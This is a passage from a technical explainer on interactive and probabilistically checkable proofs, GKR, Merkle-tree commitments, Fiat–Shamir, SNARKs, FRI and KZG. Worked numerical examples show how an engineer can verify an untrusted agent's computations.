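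The other is that the verifier reveals each challenge only after receiving the message it applies to. A prover that knew in advance that the first challenge would be 2 could send 8a³ + 69a + 69. Its values at 0 and 1 are 69 and 45 (146 − 101), which add up to 114, or 13 after subtracting 101. At a = 2 the polynomial gives 69, the correct value, so the prover can answer honestly from then on.

### From counting solutions to IP = PSPACE

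Lund and his colleagues used sum-check to prove how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. Arithmetisation turns a formula in which variables occur a total of S times into a polynomial whose degrees in the individual variables add up to at most S. The verifier's work therefore grows with the length of the formula, even though the number of assignments doubles with each new variable. Proving that the count is 0 shows that no assignment satisfies the formula, and nobody knows a short written proof of that in general.

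Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input length. A typical example is whether the first player in a board game can force a win, that is, whether there is a move such that for every reply there is another move, and so on. "For every x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes the "or" formula applied to them. Each step can double the polynomial's degree, so the proof includes steps that lower it by replacing x² with x, which has the same value at 0 and 1.

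Interactive proofs can't verify anything outside PSPACE. Given enough time, a program can work through the tree of all possible conversations, keeping only the current branch in memory, and calculate how often the best possible prover would succeed. Together with Shamir's result, this gives IP = PSPACE.

The theorem doesn't limit the prover's running time. The Pythagorean formula has up to 7,825 variables, so a direct sum-check prover would add up 2⁷⁸²⁵ terms, a number with 2,356 digits. The solver that settled the question ruled out huge groups of assignments together, but this protocol needs sums at random field points, where such shortcuts don't directly apply. Shamir's method is similarly slow for ordinary programs. To prove a computation that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, the prover needs at least 2^(S·log T) steps, according to MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026). For a million steps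 and only 100 bits of memory, that is about 2²⁰⁰⁰. Thaler (2017) remarks in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* that no real-world entity can act as this prover, because the problems it must solve are too hard to solve in practice.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

A protocol for delegated work has to start from computations that somebody can run. Such a protocol is doubly efficient if the honest prover does little more work than the computation itself requires and the verifier does far less. For a computation of T steps, the definition in MIT's notes allows the prover's time to grow as a power of T, but ideally it grows only in proportion to T.

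In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave such a protocol, now known as GKR, for circuits of limited depth. The circuit consists of layers of addition and multiplication gates, and its depth is the number of layers. Each gate takes its two inputs from the layer below. In principle one could apply sum-check to a single polynomial representing the whole circuit, but each layer of multiplications can double the polynomial's degree, which might exceed a trillion after 40 layers.

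In a simpler method, the verifier asks for the values of the two gates that feed the output, picks one at random, asks for its two inputs, and continues down to the input data. If the output is wrong, at least one of the two values below it must also be wrong, or the arithmetic won't match. But according to MIT, the verifier has to pick a wrong value in every layer to catch the lie, so for a circuit of depth D its chance may be only 2⁻ᴰ. For 20 layers, that is about one in a million.

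GKR also goes down layer by layer, but it asks about the multilinear extension of each layer's values, where a single wrong gate affects almost every point. Let W̃ᵢ be the extension for layer i, with the output at layer 0. The values of neighbouring layers satisfy

W̃ᵢ(z) = Σ_{b,c} [ addᵢ(z,b,c) · (W̃ᵢ₊₁(b) + W̃ᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z,b,c) · W̃ᵢ₊₁(b) · W̃ᵢ₊₁(c) ],

where b and c run over the addresses of all gates in the layer below. The polynomials addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. If z is the address of an addition gate, addᵢ(z,b,c) is 1 when its inputs come from b and c, and 0 for all other pairs of addresses; multᵢ does the same for multiplication gates. The right-hand side is a sum over combinations of 0 and 1, so sum-check applies to it.

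The two generators give a small example. Their total revenue is 3 · 5 + 4 · 9 = 51. Computing it takes a layer with two multiplications, which give 15 and 36, and one addition. The prover claims that the total is 51, again in the field of 101 elements.

- The verifier asks for the inputs of the addition, and the prover answers 15 and 36, which add up to 51. To merge these two claims into one, the prover sends the middle layer's extension, 15 + 21t. It gives the right values at t = 0 and t = 1. The verifier picks t = 2, and the claim is now that the extension equals 57 there.
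- The first multiplication uses the table entries f(0,0) and f(0,1), and the second uses f(1,0) and f(1,1). With this regular wiring, the sum needs only one variable u. At the point 2, it is the sum of (3u − 1) · f̃(u,0) · f̃(u,1) over u = 0 and u = 1. The prover sends this polynomial as 12u³ + 47u² + 28u − 15. Its values at 0 and 1 are −15 and 72, which add up to 57. The verifier picks u = 3, where the polynomial gives 816, or 8 in this field.
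- The prover states that f̃(3,0) = 6 and f̃(3,1) = 17. The verifier computes the wiring factor 3u − 1 = 8 itself and checks that 8 · 6 · 17 = 816.
- To merge the two new claims, the prover sends 6 + 11t for the values of f̃ on the line from (3,0) to (3,1). The verifier picks t = 5, which gives 61. It then computes f̃(3,5) = 3 + 3 + 10 + 45 = 61 from the four original numbers and accepts.

If the prover had claimed 52, it would have had to misstate 15 or 36, then one of the values below, and finally a value of the input's extension, which the verifier can compute. The merging step matters more in larger circuits because each layer turns one claim into two. Without merging, the verifier would have to check about a million claims after 20 layers.

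### Wide and shallow computations

A circuit with 20 layers of 65,536 gates each has about 1.3 million gates. Addresses within a layer have 16 bits, so sum-check runs over 32 variables per layer, and the prover sends three numbers for each variable. The merging step adds 17 more numbers per layer. In total the prover sends about 2,260 numbers, or 36 kilobytes with a field of 2¹²⁸ elements. For a circuit of size S and depth d with an input of length n, the verifier's time grows as n + d·log S if it can evaluate the wiring polynomials quickly.

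A direct implementation of the prover takes time proportional to S³, or around 10¹⁸ steps for a million gates. Each gate has only one pair of inputs, so the wiring tables are almost entirely zeros. In 2012 Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler used this to reduce the time to S·log S.

The verifier's work still grows in proportion to the circuit's depth, so the protocol suits calculations that do many steps in parallel, but not long chains of dependent steps. A one-hour simulation at a billion steps per second has 3.6 × 10¹² steps. If each depends on the one before, the circuit has at least that many layers. With 40 rounds per layer and a hundredth of a second per round, the conversation would take about 46,000 years, while the engineer's laptop could repeat all million simulations in 14 years.

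Width is much less of a problem. The million simulations all use the same circuit on different data, and a version of GKR takes advantage of this. The verifier prepares the wiring polynomials for just one copy of the circuit, however many copies there are. The prover takes only a constant factor longer than the simulations themselves once the number of copies exceeds the logarithm of the size of one copy.

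### A protocol for matrix products

A general method for circuits forces the prover to carry out the computation gate by gate, even if it knows a faster way. In 2013 Thaler published a protocol for matrix products without this drawback. If C = AB, the multilinear extensions of the three matrices satisfy

C̃(x, y) = Σ_b Ã(x, b) · B̃(b, y),

where b runs over the addresses of the columns of A, which are also those of the rows of B. To check a claimed value of C̃ at a random point (r₁, r₂), the two parties run sum-check over b. The verifier ends up needing one value of Ã and one value of B̃, both of which it can compute by going through the matrices once.

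For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the addresses have 14 bits, so the prover sends 14 polynomials with three coefficients each, or 42 numbers. The prover can compute C with any algorithm. The proof then takes about n² more operations, compared with n³ for schoolbook multiplication, so it slows the prover by only a fraction of a percent.

Freivalds' check is even simpler, but the verifier needs the whole matrix C, which is often only an intermediate result. To count the triangles in a network, for example, one can square the matrix A that records which nodes are connected, multiply each entry of A² by the matching entry of A, add up the products and divide by 6. With a million nodes, A² has 10¹² entries. The interactive protocol first applies sum-check to the final sum, which leaves a claim about one value of the extension of A², and then checks that claim with the matrix protocol. The prover sends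 180 numbers in all and never sends A².

Repeated squaring extends this to high powers of a matrix, and from there to any program with little memory. The matrix records which state of the program's memory leads to which other state in one step, and a high power of it shows where the program ends up. But with S bits of memory, the matrix has to cover at least 2ˢ states, and the prover has to handle all of them, although the actual run passes through very few.

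### A constant number of rounds

Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, removed this exponential cost and reduced the number of rounds to a constant. Their protocol, first published in 2016, covers computations that take polynomial time and use S bits of memory, where S is at most a small power of the input length n. The honest prover takes polynomial time. For any fixed δ above 0, the communication is n^δ times a power of S, and the verifier's running time is that amount plus a term nearly proportional to n.

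The construction builds proofs for long computations out of proofs for short ones. To prove a claim about k·T steps, the prover sends the k − 1 intermediate states of the machine, which splits the claim into k claims about T steps each. Checking each one separately would take k times as much work, and checking only a few could miss a false claim among the rest. Reingold and colleagues therefore developed a way to check the k claims together with much less work than k separate proofs would take. This required protocols in which only one prover strategy succeeds, so that a prover who departs from it will probably fail even if the statement is true.

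The protocol's communication and verifier time are close to the best possible. Any statement that an interactive proof can establish with B units of communication and verifier time can also be decided with memory polynomial in B, so the dependence on S is unavoidable. Under plausible conjectures, a constant-round protocol also can't use much less than n^δ communication. But these bounds describe growth rates, so the protocol may still be slow on a particular machine, and the memory restriction excludes many programs.

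Practical progress since then has come largely from faster sum-check provers. In 2019 Tiancheng Xie and colleagues reduced the GKR prover's time to a constant multiple of the circuit size for any layered circuit. Work from 2021 removed the need for layering. Making a circuit layered can multiply its size by a factor of up to its depth. The data in a computation are often small numbers, but soundness requires challenges from a very large field, where multiplication is slower. Thaler's method in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* also saves time by keeping most of the prover's multiplications among small numbers, which means more multiplications in total but fewer slow ones.

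### The verifier's last step

After the last round of GKR, the verifier has to evaluate the multilinear extension of the input at one random point, which takes one pass through the data. The point depends only on the verifier's random choices, so the verifier can make them beforehand, keep them secret, and update a running total as the data come in. A company could process its meter readings this way and then delete them, keeping only the total and the coordinates of the point for a later check.

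The verifier also has to evaluate the wiring polynomials, which requires a short description of the circuit. According to MIT, the verifier can't store the whole circuit and must be able to work out the connections as it goes. Circuits with a repeating pattern usually allow this. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can do the work once, in time proportional to the size of the circuit, and spread that work over many inputs, but this saves nothing for a single run.

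The verifier needs a formula, not just a program it can run, because the random point is not a real input. A simulator can't compute an output for line a in state 2, line b in state 3 and line c in state 6, but the formula a(b + c − bc) gives −18 at that point, or 83 in the field of 101 elements. If the answer comes from a human judge or a database, there is no formula to evaluate, and the protocol can't be completed in this form.

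Even with a formula, the verifier needs a polynomial it can evaluate quickly. The multilinear extension of a condition on n variables, evaluated at (½, …, ½) and multiplied by 2ⁿ, gives the number of combinations that satisfy the condition. For the blackout condition, this is 8 · ½ · (½ + ½ − ¼) = 3. If a verifier could quickly evaluate the multilinear extension of every formula, it could quickly count the solutions without help, and nobody knows how to do that. The verifier therefore uses the polynomial that arithmetisation produces directly from the formula, which can have a higher degree but takes no longer to evaluate than the formula.

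The last step also requires the verifier to have all of the input. If the prover claims that some witness exists, such as confidential network data that pass a safety test, the witness is part of the test's input, so the prover would have to send it in full. ZKProof (2020), a standards initiative for cryptographic proofs, points out that sum-check alone does not make such proofs shorter than the witness, and there is strong evidence that no interactive proof of such a claim can be shorter. Arguments that combine sum-check with cryptographic commitments can be shorter, but they give only the weaker guarantee of computational soundness.

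## Proofs that can be checked by reading a few places

In a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), the prover writes out the answers to every question the verifier could ask, so it doesn't have to be there to respond, as it would in an interactive proof. The verifier picks a few random places in this long proof, reads only those, and accepts or rejects.

Checking a few random lines of an ordinary proof will almost certainly miss a single wrong one, just as the engineer's spot checks miss one falsified simulation. An error-correcting code spreads the error over the whole text. The Hadamard code replaces a string of bits with a list of sums, one for every possible selection of its bits, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The string 101 becomes 01011010, and 111 becomes 01101001. Although the strings differ in only one bit, their lists differ in four of eight places. Any two different strings give lists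 that differ in exactly half of all places. We can see this by choosing a bit where the strings differ and pairing each selection that omits it with the same selection plus that bit. The lists differ at exactly one member of each pair.

A prover can encode a false derivation as easily as a correct one, so the verifier also needs a way to check from the encoding that the derivation follows the rules.

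### What the prover writes

The Hadamard PCP proves that a system of quadratic equations has a solution, where every variable is 0 or 1 and sums are again modulo 2. The record of any computation can be written as such a system, as Wu explains in *PCP (i)*. Each gate gets a variable for its output and contributes an equation. For example, a gate that computes "a and b" contributes y = ab, where y is its output.

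Suppose three switches in the grid can be closed (1) or open (0), and the agent claims that some setting satisfies

x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₁x₃ = 1.

The solution is (1, 0, 1). The agent multiplies every variable by every variable, which gives nine bits: x₁x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and so on up to x₃x₃. These include the variables themselves, because x·x = x when x is 0 or 1. The agent writes the Hadamard encoding of these nine bits, a table of 2⁹ = 512 entries. Each entry has a nine-bit address that specifies which products to add. For example, the address 101 010 000 stands for x₁x₁ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₂. Only x₁x₁, x₁x₃, x₃x₁ and x₃x₃ equal 1, so each entry is the sum of the first, third, seventh and ninth bits of its address.

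### One round with numbers

The verifier starts with the linearity test. It picks two random addresses, adds them bit by bit, and checks that the entry at the resulting address is the sum of the other two entries. A table that always passes is linear, meaning that it encodes some nine bits.

Let ε be the share of entries in which the prover's table differs from the nearest linear table. Katz (2008), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, proves that the test rejects with probability at least ε. For each linear table L, let c_L be the share of entries where the prover's table agrees with L minus the share where it disagrees. The squares of all the c_L add up to 1, and the largest c_L is 1 − 2ε. The test accepts with probability

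½ + ½ Σ c_L³ ≤ ½ + ½ (1 − 2ε) Σ c_L² = 1 − ε.

The nine encoded bits might still not be the products of any three switch settings. The consistency test picks two random selections of variables, for example x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. Their product is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₂ + x₂x₃, which has its own entry. The verifier looks up all three values and checks that the third is the product of the other two.

A dishonest agent could falsify just the few entries that this test uses, and the linearity test would probably miss them. The verifier therefore never reads those entries directly. To find the value at address v, it picks a random address r, reads the entries at r and r + v, and adds them. Each address is uniformly random on its own, so if at most 1/48 of the table is wrong, the lookup fails with probability at most 1/24.

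Finally, the verifier picks a random subset of the equations and adds them up. If any equation fails, the sum fails for exactly half of all subsets. Adding x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁x₃ = 1 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ = 0, which the verifier checks with one more lookup.

| Step | Addresses read | Entries | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 110 010 001, 011 100 101, 101 110 100 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Look up x₁ + x₂ | 010 111 101, 110 101 101 | 0, 1 | value 1 |
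| Look up x₂ + x₃ | 111 000 010, 111 010 011 | 0, 1 | value 1 |
| Look up their product | 101 001 110, 110 010 110 | 1, 0 | value 1 = 1 · 1 |
| Sum of two equations | 001 100 011, 100 110 011 | 0, 0 | value 0 = 1 + 1 |

The verifier has read 11 of the 512 entries, and it would read 11 for a system of any size.

If the last equation is changed to x₁x₂ = 1, it contradicts x₁ + x₂ = 1. If the agent keeps its table for (1, 0, 1), the new equation fails, and half of all subsets expose the failure. If the agent instead changes the encoded bit for x₁x₂ to 1, the table is still linear and satisfies all three equations, but it gives x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₁x₂ = 1. The consistency test detects this whenever its first selection includes x₁ and its second includes x₂, which happens a quarter of the time. Katz shows that if a system has no solution, the verifier rejects every possible table with probability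 at least 1/48 per round. After 1,317 rounds, the verifier has read 14,487 bits, less than two kilobytes, and the probability that a false claim survives is below one in a trillion.

The table is too large to be practical. For n variables it has 2 to the power n² entries, so with 18 variables it has 2³²⁴, more than the number of particles in the visible universe. A record of a real computation has millions of variables. The construction is still useful as a component, because proofs of the PCP theorem apply it to very small subproblems.

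### The PCP theorem

NP is the class of problems for which a true statement has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. The PCP theorem states that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time verifier that, for a statement of n bits, tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the proof. If the statement is true, some proof makes the verifier always accept. If it is false, the verifier accepts any proof with probability at most 1/2.

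The limit on coin tosses keeps the proof short. With R tosses, the verifier has only 2ᴿ possible runs, so if it reads q bits in each, it reads at most q·2ᴿ places in the proof across all runs. For 30 tosses and three bits per run, that is about 3.2 billion places. With O(log n) tosses, the proof's length is polynomial in n. The Hadamard verifier tosses more than n² coins, which is why its table can be so long.

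Three bits are enough if the verifier tolerates a higher error per round. Johan Håstad proved that one can turn any NP statement into a formula with three variables per clause. If the statement is true, some assignment satisfies every clause, and if it is false, no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of them. The written proof is an assignment, and in each round the verifier checks one random clause. About 210 rounds, or 630 bits, reduce the error to one in a trillion. An ordinary translation into clauses offers no such guarantee, because even when the statement is false, some assignment may violate only one clause in a million.

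The verifier must still read the whole statement, because if it skips even one bit, it can't know what the prover is proving, as Kalai (2023) points out in a lecture. A variant, the PCP of proximity, lets the verifier sample the input as well as the proof, but guarantees only that the input is close to one for which the statement holds.

The theorem also guarantees only that a proof exists, not that anyone can write it in a reasonable time. For cryptographic use, Kalai separately requires that the prover can compute the proof efficiently from the statement and a witness. For the engineer's million simulations, the witness is the complete record of the runs. The agent still has to produce that record, but the engineer no longer has to read it.

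### Shorter proofs

The 1991 method of Babai and colleagues turns a record of length N into a proof of length at most about N^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above 0. The verifier's time is (log N)^O(1/ε), provided that the statement is given in an error-correcting code. They warn against making ε too small, since a smaller ε shortens the proof but increases the verifier's time. For the million simulations, which take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps, suppose that the record has one entry per step and that the exponent O(1/ε) is exactly 1/ε. With ε = 1/10, the proof is about 72 times as long as the record, and the verifier needs 62¹⁰ steps, nearly a quarter of the original computation. Raising ε to 1/2 cuts the verifier's work to fewer than 4,000 steps but makes the proof almost two billion times as long as the record.

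Others reduced the number of coin tosses and bits read while leaving the statement in its usual form. In 1991, Uriel Feige and colleagues reduced both to O(log n · log log n). *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998; first version 1992) reduced both to O(log n), then cut the number of bits read further. Soon afterwards, Arora and four other colleagues reduced the number of bits read to a constant, which completed the theorem.

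These proofs are much shorter than the Hadamard table because they encode the witness as a low-degree polynomial. Kalai builds a simple version from GKR by writing down the prover's reply to every possible series of challenges. For the three-round sum-check exchange in the field of 101 elements, the proof contains one first message, 101 second messages and 10,201 third messages. The verifier reads one from each round. With suitable parameters, the proof has polynomial length, and the verifier reads a number of bits that grows as a power of log n. Reducing that number to a constant takes further steps.

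Irit Dinur found a simpler proof of the theorem in 2005. She starts with a large set of small constraints, of which an attempted proof of a false claim may violate only one. Each round of her transformation at least doubles the share of violated constraints, while that share is small, and makes the set only a constant factor larger. After about log n rounds, every attempted proof of a false claim violates at least a fixed share of the constraints, so a verifier that checks one at random has at least a fixed chance of finding a violation. Combined with earlier work by Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan, this gives proofs of quasilinear length (n times a power of log n) of which the verifier reads only a constant number of bits.

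Proof length matters in practice. According to Quanta Magazine, a PCP from the 1990s for any practical computation would have taken thousands of years to produce and needed a hard drive the size of a planet. Kalai notes that practitioners dislike even quadratic length and want linear or quasilinear proofs. More recent work adds properties at about the same length. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024) achieves a small soundness error, and *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) gives proofs that hide the witness from anyone who reads only a limited part of them.

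### The proof must be fixed before the questions

As with the challenges in sum-check, the prover must write the proof before it learns which places the verifier will read. In practice, the agent may never write the proof down. Babai and colleagues suggest saving space by having a program compute each entry on request, but they note that the program can cheat by adapting its answers to earlier questions.

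In the earlier contradictory system, the verifier can test the equation x₁x₂ = 1 alone by asking for the entries at 101 001 110 and 111 001 110, which differ only in the bit for x₁x₂. In the table for (1, 0, 1), both entries are 1. They add up to 0 modulo 2, but the equation requires 1, so the verifier rejects. An agent that answers each question as it arrives can avoid this. It answers 1 to the first question. When the second arrives, it adds the two addresses, finds that the verifier is looking up x₁x₂, and answers 0. If it answers the other tests from the table for (1, 0, 1), it passes every round, although the system has no solution. In a written table, that 0 would stay at its address in every later round and give the wrong value for other lookups.

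Babai and colleagues address this by running a second copy of the program separately. After questioning the original, the verifier picks one of its questions at random, puts it to the copy, and rejects if the answers differ. The copy doesn't receive the other questions, so its possible answers in that round amount to a fixed table. With the Hadamard PCP, a verifier reading that table would reject a false claim with probability at least 1/48. When the table's answers would lead to rejection, the original can pass only if at least one of its 11 answers differs from the table. The verifier picks such a question with probability at least 1/11, so it rejects a false claim in each round with probability at least 1/528.

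This is a multi-prover proof, a model that Michael Ben-Or and colleagues introduced in 1988. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they must not communicate once the questions start. In 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that such protocols can verify statements whose witnesses are exponentially long. The soundness is statistical, but the engineer has to be sure that the two copies can't exchange messages, which is hard if both run on servers that the agent's operator controls.

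If the agent commits to the whole proof by sending a hash of it before receiving the questions, the engineer can use a single agent instead of keeping two copies apart. However, she gets only computational soundness, and the agent has to compute every entry of the proof, including the many that nobody will read.

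## From long proofs to short ones: commitments and SNARKs

A single hash of the whole proof stops the agent from changing any entry, but the engineer would have to hash the whole proof again to check one entry. Ralph Merkle solved this problem in 1979 with a tree of hashes. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, called the root, which is the commitment.

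Take a proof with four entries, a, b, c and d. To open c, the prover sends c, the hash of d, and the hash that covers a and b. The verifier hashes c, combines the result with the hash of d, combines that with the hash covering a and b, and compares the outcome with the root. Any other value in place of c gives a different root, unless the prover has found a collision.

With 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, the path from an entry to the root has 30 steps. An opening therefore contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, plus the entry. Making the proof a thousand times as long adds only ten hashes to each opening. Building the tree takes about two billion hashes, or a few minutes on one processor core at ten million hashes per second.

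### Kilian's four messages

In 1992 Joe Kilian combined a Merkle tree with a PCP and obtained the first succinct argument. It takes four messages.

1. The verifier picks a collision-resistant hash function at random from a large family and sends it to the prover, who therefore can't have prepared collisions in advance.
2. The prover writes the PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
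3. The verifier sends the random coin tosses that determine which places of the PCP to read.
4. The prover sends the entries at those places with their openings. The verifier checks each opening against the root and then runs the PCP's own test on the entries.

With the three-bit test based on Håstad's theorem, reading 630 bits reduces the error to one in a trillion. If the PCP has 2³⁰ entries, each opening takes 960 bytes, so all 630 take about 605 kilobytes. The total is somewhat smaller if the prover sends each shared hash only once.

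Soundness is only computational, because many different proofs have the same 32-byte root. A prover with unlimited computing power could wait for the questions and then find openings that fit both the root and the answers it wants to give. For a good 256-bit hash function, the best known way to find even one collision takes around 2¹²⁸ hashes.

*Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) proves that the soundness error is at most the PCP's error, plus the probability that the prover can open the same position to two different values, plus a small term. The proof takes a cheating prover that succeeds and reruns it many times from just after it sends the root, with new questions each time. If two answers for the same position disagree, they reveal a collision; otherwise, the answers can be assembled into one fixed PCP that passes more often than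 any PCP for a false statement should.

The restarts weaken the bound. For an attacker who takes 2⁶⁴ steps against a 256-bit hash and a PCP with 2³⁰ entries, the bound adds about one in seven million to the PCP's error, ignoring constant factors. An analysis that treats the hash as a random function needs no restarts and adds only about 2⁻¹²⁸. No known attack exploits this difference, so it reflects what researchers can prove from collision resistance alone.

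### Deriving the questions from a hash

Kilian's verifier has to be present to send the questions. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) removes this interaction. The prover hashes the statement and the root with a second hash function and uses the output in place of the verifier's coin tosses. It then opens the positions selected by that output and publishes the root and the openings as a single message. Anyone can recompute the questions and check the answers. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had used the same step for digital signatures in 1986, so it is known as the Fiat–Shamir method.

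The prover can't choose the questions first, because they depend on the root. But it can change one entry, compute the new root, and see whether the new questions miss the lie. In Kilian's protocol, the engineer would notice a long series of failed attempts, but here the prover makes them in private. If each attempt has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, a prover making a million attempts per second would need about 12 days. An error of 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt makes the search infeasible, but the three-bit test must then be repeated until it has read 1,995 bits, and the openings grow to about 1.9 megabytes.

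Micali's security proof treats the hash as a random function, which no real program is. A later section describes attacks that exploit this difference. The guarantee is again computational. Micali illustrates this with a proof found in the sand on a beach, which would be convincing only because wind and waves are very unlikely to produce a proof of a false statement by chance within the age of the universe.

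A proof of this kind is a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Of knowledge" means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof must have a witness, in the sense that one could extract it from their program. This matters when data appears in the statement only as a hash. Suppose the engineer knows only the hash of the scenario list, and the agent proves that *some* list with this hash leads to no blackouts. Countless lists have that hash, so the claim is probably true of one of them even if the real list leads to a blackout. If the agent must also know such a list, that list must be the real one unless the agent has found a collision.

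### Replacing the long proof with polynomials

PCPs still take too much computation to write, so the systems in use spread the proof over several rounds. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover commits to a table, receives a random challenge, commits to another table that depends on the challenge, and so on. At the end, the verifier reads a few entries across the tables. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* shows how to use Merkle trees and hashes to turn such a protocol into a single message.

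The prover can then retry each round separately. The protocol from the first section has 40 rounds that each catch a cheating prover half the time, so when it is run interactively, a cheating prover succeeds about one time in a trillion. With the Fiat–Shamir method, a cheating prover needs only about two attempts per round, or about 80 in total. Each round must therefore be hard to pass by luck.

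In many systems, the tables are polynomials, and the prover uses a polynomial commitment. This is a short value that fixes a whole polynomial and lets the prover later reveal its value at any point, together with a short proof that the value is right. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) sets out the recipe. One starts with a protocol in which the verifier can query the prover's polynomials directly, then replaces each polynomial with a commitment and each query with a value and its proof. Apart from the protocol's ordinary messages, the size is

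(commitment size) · (number of polynomials) + (size of an opening proof) · (number of queries).

With a polynomial commitment, the verifier no longer has to evaluate the polynomial itself at the end of sum-check. In the example of the two generators, the verifier had to compute f̃(3,5) = 61 from the four original numbers. If the prover has committed to f̃ beforehand, it can open the commitment to prove that this value is 61. The verifier then doesn't need the numbers, and they don't have to be secret. For a sum over 20 variables, the prover sends 80 field elements of 16 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes, plus a commitment and an opening. The size of the whole proof then depends mostly on the commitment.

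Commitments also make long chains of dependent steps manageable. GKR takes a separate series of rounds for each layer, which made verifying an hour-long simulation infeasible. A prover that commits to the complete record can include all the intermediate states. Each state must follow from the previous one, which gives a small separate condition for each step, and the verifier can test a random combination of all these conditions at once.

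### FRI: a commitment made of hashes

FRI, which Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs only a hash function. The prover evaluates the polynomial at more points than its degree requires and commits to the values with a Merkle tree. It then has to show that the values come from a low-degree polynomial.

Take f(x) = 3 + x + 2x² + 5x³ in the field of 17 elements, with a table of eight values. In the commit phase, the prover splits f into its even and odd powers. With y = x², the even part is 3 + 2y and the odd part, after taking out one factor x, is 1 + 5y. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 4, and the prover folds the parts together:

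(3 + 2y) + 4 · (1 + 5y) = 7 + 22y = 7 + 5y.

The degree and the number of points have both halved. The prover commits to the new table, receives another challenge, say 3, and folds 7 + 5y into the constant 7 + 3 · 5 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

| Layer | Polynomial | Points | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + x + 2x² + 5x³ | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 15, 13, 9 | 11, 2, 2, 13, 16, 3, 0, 11 |
| 1 | 7 + 5y | 1, 4, 16, 13 | 12, 10, 2, 4 |
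| 2 | 5 | 1, 16 | 5, 5 |

In the query phase, the verifier picks a random point, say 2, and the prover opens the values at 2 and −2 (which is 15 mod 17), which are 2 and 3. Half their sum is 11, the even part at y = 4. Their difference divided by 2 · 2 is 4, the odd part. The fold should give 11 + 4 · 4 = 27, or 10, and layer 1 does have 10 at y = 4. The verifier then asks for the value at −4 and checks the next fold in the same way.

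If the prover had added x⁴ to f, the last layer would be 6 at one point and 4 at the other, so it would not be constant. The prover could hide this only by falsifying entries along the way. According to *FASTAR* (2026), FRI certifies that the table is close to a low-degree polynomial. A few wrong entries may go unnoticed, but the others still determine the polynomial.

To open a value such as f(3) = 6, the prover runs FRI on the quotient (f(x) − 6)/(x − 3), which is a polynomial exactly when f(3) = 6. Here the quotient is 5x² + 1. The verifier computes any entry of the quotient from the matching entry of f.

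The proof's size comes from the hashes. Suppose a polynomial has 2²⁰ coefficients and the prover writes down 2²² values, keeping the values at x and −x together in the tree. A query goes through 20 layers, whose openings contain 21 + 20 + … + 2 = 230 hashes. Together with the values, that is 8,000 bytes. With four values per coefficient, the best proven bounds allow a bad table to pass each query with probability roughly 1/2, so reducing the error to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes about 128 queries, or one megabyte. Designers shrink the proof by sharing hashes, folding more than two parts at once, or assuming that each query is more likely to catch a bad table than anyone has proved. The last option has become less attractive because researchers recently disproved some of the conjectures behind it.

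### KZG: a commitment of 48 bytes

Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published KZG in 2010. It uses a group in which anyone can compute gˢ from a number s, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from gˢ. In a setup phase, someone picks a secret s, publishes g, gˢ, g^(s²), g^(s³) and so on, and deletes s. The prover can combine the published values to compute

C = g^f(s),

the commitment to f, without knowing s. To open f(3) = 6, it again divides f(x) − 6 by x − 3 and sends g^q(s), where q is the quotient 5x² + 1. The verifier must check that

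f(s) − 6 = q(s) · (s − 3),

although all these numbers are hidden in exponents. The group has a special operation, called a pairing, that makes it possible to test one such multiplication without revealing the numbers. If s is 10, for example, f(s) = 11 and q(s) = 8, and both sides equal 5 in the field of 17 elements.

*Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) notes that both the commitment and the opening have constant size. On a widely used elliptic curve, each takes 48 bytes, regardless of how many coefficients f has.

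These savings depend on the prover not knowing s. Suppose the prover knows that s = 10 and wants to claim that f(3) = 7. It needs a number that gives 11 − 7 = 4 when multiplied by 10 − 3 = 7. That number is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21, which equals 4 in this field. The prover sends g³, and the verifier accepts. Usually many people contribute to s, and it stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their share. The 2023 setup for Ethereum, a public blockchain, had more than 140,000 contributions. If the engineer is the only verifier, she can run the setup herself and keep s from the agent.

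A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to recover s from gˢ and then forge openings. It would weaken hash functions far less, and researchers have proved that Micali's construction resists quantum attackers if the hash behaves like a random function.

### The main families

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, has the shortest proofs, at three group elements, but needs a separate setup for each circuit. PLONK, from 2019, needs one setup for all circuits up to a certain size. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) calls the per-circuit setup impractical for typical large-scale applications, but this setup is less of a problem for a company that runs the same simulator every week. STARKs replace the setup with hash-based commitments such as FRI. Spartan, which Srinath Setty introduced in 2019, uses sum-check to test all of a circuit's conditions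 and can be combined with different commitments.

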